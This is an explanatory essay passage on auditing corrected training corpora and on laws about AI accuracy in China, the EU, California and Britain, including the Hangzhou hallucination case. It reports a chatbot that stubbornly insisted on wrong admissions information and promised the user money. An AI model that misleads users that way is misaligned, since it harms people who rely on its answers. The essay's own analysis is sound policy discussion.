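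### Making corrections open to challenge

A developer could start by publishing its criteria for corrections. One rule might be to update population figures from the latest census but never alter a quotation or a dated report. Critics could then object to a rule before it produced a bad result. But publishing the criteria would not show whether the model making the corrections had followed them.

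Keeping the original text makes it possible to check the rewrite and undo mistakes. Storing it is also cheap, since fifteen trillion tokens of English take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Publishing the originals could lead to copyright claims, but a developer could still show the text to an auditor.

A public list of edits would let anyone find the change to Otterby's population and the reason for it. Wikipedia keeps such a history for every article. Grokipedia has a weaker version, in which readers can suggest changes and each article has a log of Grok's decisions. But DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to mention that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Updates resumed in late September.

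After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the log also listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, even where the new wording had stayed in the article. DiResta and Robertson could detect this change only because researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved earlier entries. A list of edits is therefore much more useful if someone outside the company keeps a copy.

Outside auditors could check a random sample of the corrections against the originals instead of reading the whole corpus. If 30 corrections in a sample of 1,000 had made a true statement false, the error rate would probably be between 2 and 4 percent. At six minutes per correction, the work would take 100 hours. Auditors could also test for political slant by inserting equally false claims that favor the left and the right, and counting how many of each the model corrects. The same test would work on any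 model that a developer uses to rewrite text, including Grok and ChatGPT.

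## Laws that require accurate training data

A company that rewrites its corpus, as xAI plans to, does not have to let outsiders check the result unless a law requires it. China has gone furthest in regulating the content of training data, and its rules for public chatbots mention truth. The EU, Britain and California mostly require companies to disclose information, or to be accurate in what they record and state about particular people.

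### China's draft and final rules

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), required developers to be able to "ensure" the veracity and accuracy of the data they used in pretraining and later training. A contributor to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* thought this requirement might force Chinese developers to build much better filters.

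No developer could have met a duty to ensure that training data is true. The checker in the earlier calculation was right 95 percent of the time and still left 300 million false claims in the corpus. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) replaced the duty to ensure truth with a duty to improve it. Seven agencies issued the final text in July 2023, and it took effect that August.

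| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must be able to "ensure" its truth and accuracy | Developers must take effective measures to "increase" its truth and accuracy |
| Answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Developers must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Prohibited content | Includes false information | Includes "fake and harmful information" |
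| After a prohibited answer | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of its own, though regulators can suspend a service |
| Scope | Research, development and public services | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |

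The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*, describes this as a shift from requiring outcomes to requiring a process. A developer who takes sensible steps can therefore comply even if many falsehoods remain in the data. The measures do not define which steps are effective, but inspectors can require a developer to explain where its data came from and how people labelled it.

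The narrower ban on false content matters too. Otterby's old population is false information, but hardly harmful.

### What the technical standard tests

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, contains the details. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Chinese standards with a "T" in their number are formally voluntary, but this one supports the registration process for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

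For training data, the procedure has four steps.

1. Before collecting text from a source, such as a web domain or a public dataset, the developer examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the developer may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the developer samples each source again and applies the same cut-off.
3. The developer filters all the remaining data, using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and human spot checks.
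4. In the final assessment, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software examines at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass.

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the developer has to update it every week. Assessors also draw 1,000 items from the data the developer collected itself and check for records of each item's source and collection time.

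These tests look for prohibited content, most of which has nothing to do with falsehood. An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks, and the tests of training data focus on 29 of them, including inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography, discrimination and copyright infringement. The 29 also include "false and harmful information" and defamation. The other two risks concern sensitive services such as medical and financial advice, and one of them is content that is "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception".

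A travel site that gives Otterby's old population figure would therefore pass. An accurate report of a scandal could fail if an assessor thought it harmed the national image. A keyword list would also flag articles that refute a rumour.

A regulator could use the same kind of sampling to measure falsehood. If 2 percent of the claims in a corpus were false, checking 4,000 random claims would probably give an estimate between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. At six minutes per claim, that would take 400 hours. But it would not find the false claims outside the sample, and it would almost certainly miss a small attack. If one document in 100,000 were poisoned, roughly the lowest share that had an effect in the medical study, a sample of 4,000 documents would have a 4 percent chance of including a poisoned one.

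The standard has more extensive accuracy requirements for post-training. People check a sample from each batch of labelled examples used to teach a model to perform tasks. The developer must relabel the batch if they find inaccurate content and discard it if they find illegal or unhealthy content. Developers must also bring the model's answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This test is workable for most school science, but it can count against a true theory that is not yet widely accepted, such as continental drift in 1940.

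A companion standard covers training data in more detail. Its draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), requires a developer to attach the web address to every document it takes from a website. For post-training examples written by a model, the developer must record the model's version and the date. Such records would identify a dataset's source more precisely than a description like "ChatGPT, version unspecified". China issued the final version of the standard in April 2025.

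It is hard to tell how strictly the authorities apply these rules. The Georgetown University translators of the 2025 standard say it is unclear whether its stricter parts can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### False answers in Chinese courts

In early 2025 a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

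The court dismissed his claim that December, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court interpreted the duty to improve accuracy as a duty to make reasonable efforts. It found the company not at fault because the company had used the industry's usual methods and displayed clear warnings. It also said that companies must review illegal content more strictly than inaccurate content, and that services in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical standards.

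China's Supreme People's Court took a similar approach in September 2026. Under its opinion on AI disputes, a company is generally liable only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a company can be liable if someone notifies it that an answer infringes their rights and it fails to act in time. An article in the *People's Court Daily* mentions a case in which a court held a company responsible after its chatbot made up a criminal charge.

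On 26 November 2026, China's National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI. According to Xinhua, they cover lawful use, payment for data, the risks of AI output, and liability. Xinhua's summary includes no new duty to make training data accurate.

### Disclosure in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. In July 2026, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. The political agreement behind that law left the date for general-purpose models unchanged, according to the compliance blog Tech Jacks Solutions.

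Developers must summarize their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". They name their main datasets and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies can give a shorter list. The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. The Otterby council could learn from it that a developer had used a certain travel site, but not whether the site's population figure was up to date.

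California's AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose information about their training data, but doesn't require the data to be true. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a general description of the data, including its sources, when they collected it and whether they used model-written text. They must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A company that rewrote its corpus to correct errors would presumably have to say so.

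xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it takes trade secrets without compensation and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

### Accuracy about people in the EU and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires information about identifiable people to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This requirement covers the birthday of Otterby's mayor, for example, but not Otterby's population. A company must take every reasonable step, given what it uses the data for, to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay.

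The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle in two complaints against OpenAI. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. In 2025 it complained that ChatGPT had falsely said a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed this claim with true details such as his home town.

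More accurate training data might not have prevented either answer, since models also invent birthdays, and the answer about Holmen could have appeared even if no web page had accused him of anything. A duty to correct the training data would not help him if the data contained no error.

Regulators have also disagreed about whether a model contains personal data that could be corrected. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people could demand changes to its answers but not to the model itself. Later that year, the board of European data protection authorities decided that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,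 amending the AI Act*.

Britain kept the accuracy principle when it left the EU. In a 2024 consultation, the Information Commissioner's Office said that how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. A model that helps game designers invent storylines need not be accurate, but one that summarizes customers' complaints must be. The office also said that developers should know how accurate their training data is and how this affects the model's answers, and should tell businesses and users about the model's limits. A developer could meet this standard even if its training data contained many novels and old travel blogs.

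### A legal duty to tell the truth

None of these laws makes a developer generally responsible for the truth of its chatbot's answers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that a law should. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications or missing viewpoints. One such answer may do little damage, but they argue that millions of them over years could degrade what people learn from science, education and public debate.

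They looked for existing duties in EU law and found few. Most apply only to certain professions, sectors or state bodies, and many are too vague to enforce. The most promising precedent they found was a German ruling about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested damaging words after a businessman's name. The court made Google responsible for such suggestions once the company knew they were unlawful, much as Chinese companies now have to act on complaints.

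Wachter and colleagues would go further and require providers to reduce careless speech before anyone complains. The duty would cover general-purpose models and commercial products built on them. Providers would have to use open and democratic processes to align their systems with established facts and to draw on more varied and representative sources.

Data is only part of this proposal. Wachter and colleagues observe that nobody consistently fact-checks training data. They suggest that models could be made more reliable through measures such as careful data selection and labelling, better benchmarks, long-term feedback from experts, independent audits and perhaps smaller models. They do not expect clean data to solve the problem, because eliminating every error before release would require a complete and widely accepted body of knowledge to check against.

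Wachter and colleagues also doubt that warnings are effective, arguing that people easily miss them and tend to trust fluent answers. Microsoft advertised its Bing chatbot as being like "having a research assistant" while telling users elsewhere that it could make mistakes. The court in Hangzhou, by contrast, counted conspicuous warnings in the company's favour.

The proposal's main weakness is that careless speech is hard to measure, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. If the harm is slow and spread over everyone, no single user has much of a case, so a regulator would have to enforce the duty and would need a test for careless speech. The regulator could use the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which penalizes wrong answers. This would measure confident errors on factual questions, but not oversimplification or missing viewpoints.

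The two halves of the duty can also conflict. A chatbot should probably report both the council's view and the shopkeepers' on whether the Otterby bypass has cut traffic, but it should give one number for the town's current population. Somebody has to decide which questions call for several views and which call for one answer, and people are often arguing about that decision.

*Truthful AI*, the 2021 paper by Evans and colleagues, proposes a narrower standard, under which an AI system should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are false statements it could feasibly have recognized as too likely to be wrong. A chatbot would not be negligent if it gave Otterby's old population the day after the census, but it probably would be if it still did so five years later. Evans and colleagues suggest that some institutions could test systems before release and others could judge disputed statements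 afterwards.

The paper applies its standard to statements because outsiders can examine what a system says far more easily than what it believes. The institutions that Evans and colleagues suggest could still be captured in the way they warn about. The same appendix to China's standard treats defamation and harm to the national image as risks of the same general kind, which shows how little the wording would need to change for this to happen. Several independent bodies would be harder to capture, but a government determined to control them could license only the ones it liked.

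### Regulating data or regulating answers

An inspector can verify where training text came from and estimate how much of it is false, but this gives little indication of how accurate the model's answers will be. A model trained on true statements still produces some false ones, and a chatbot with web search can repeat false claims from pages that were never in its training data. Testing a sample of the answers is inexpensive and catches errors from all these causes.

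But an inspector can test a model only on questions somebody thinks to ask, and a developer can train the model to do well on a known test. Data records are more useful against deliberate poisoning, such as that by the Pravda network.

Rules on training data mostly burden the companies that pretrain models, especially small ones, though China's final measures exempt researchers who offer no public service. Rules on a model's answers also apply to businesses that build a chatbot on somebody else's model and cannot inspect its training data. If companies only have to act after a complaint, much of the work falls on the victim, who first has to find out what the chatbot is telling other people. Heavy penalties for errors could also lead companies to block harmless questions or all questions about certain people.

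A government could abuse either kind of rule, but abuse is easier to detect when the rule governs answers. Anyone can ask a Chinese and a European chatbot the same question and compare the replies, whereas few people will notice what a corpus leaves out. China's standard also says that a chatbot may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it is supposed to answer, including questions about China's political system and history. A model trained only on the approved account can answer those questions fluently without being dishonest.

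The better legal requirement for training data is to keep records and disclose sources, because a regulator can verify compliance without ruling on what is true. Legal duties of accuracy make more sense for a model's answers, and mainly where there is an accepted reference, such as the safe dose of a drug, or where a false statement harms an identifiable person. A general duty to ensure that training data is true would be very hard to enforce fairly, and it would give the government a reason to decide what data developers may use to train every new model.
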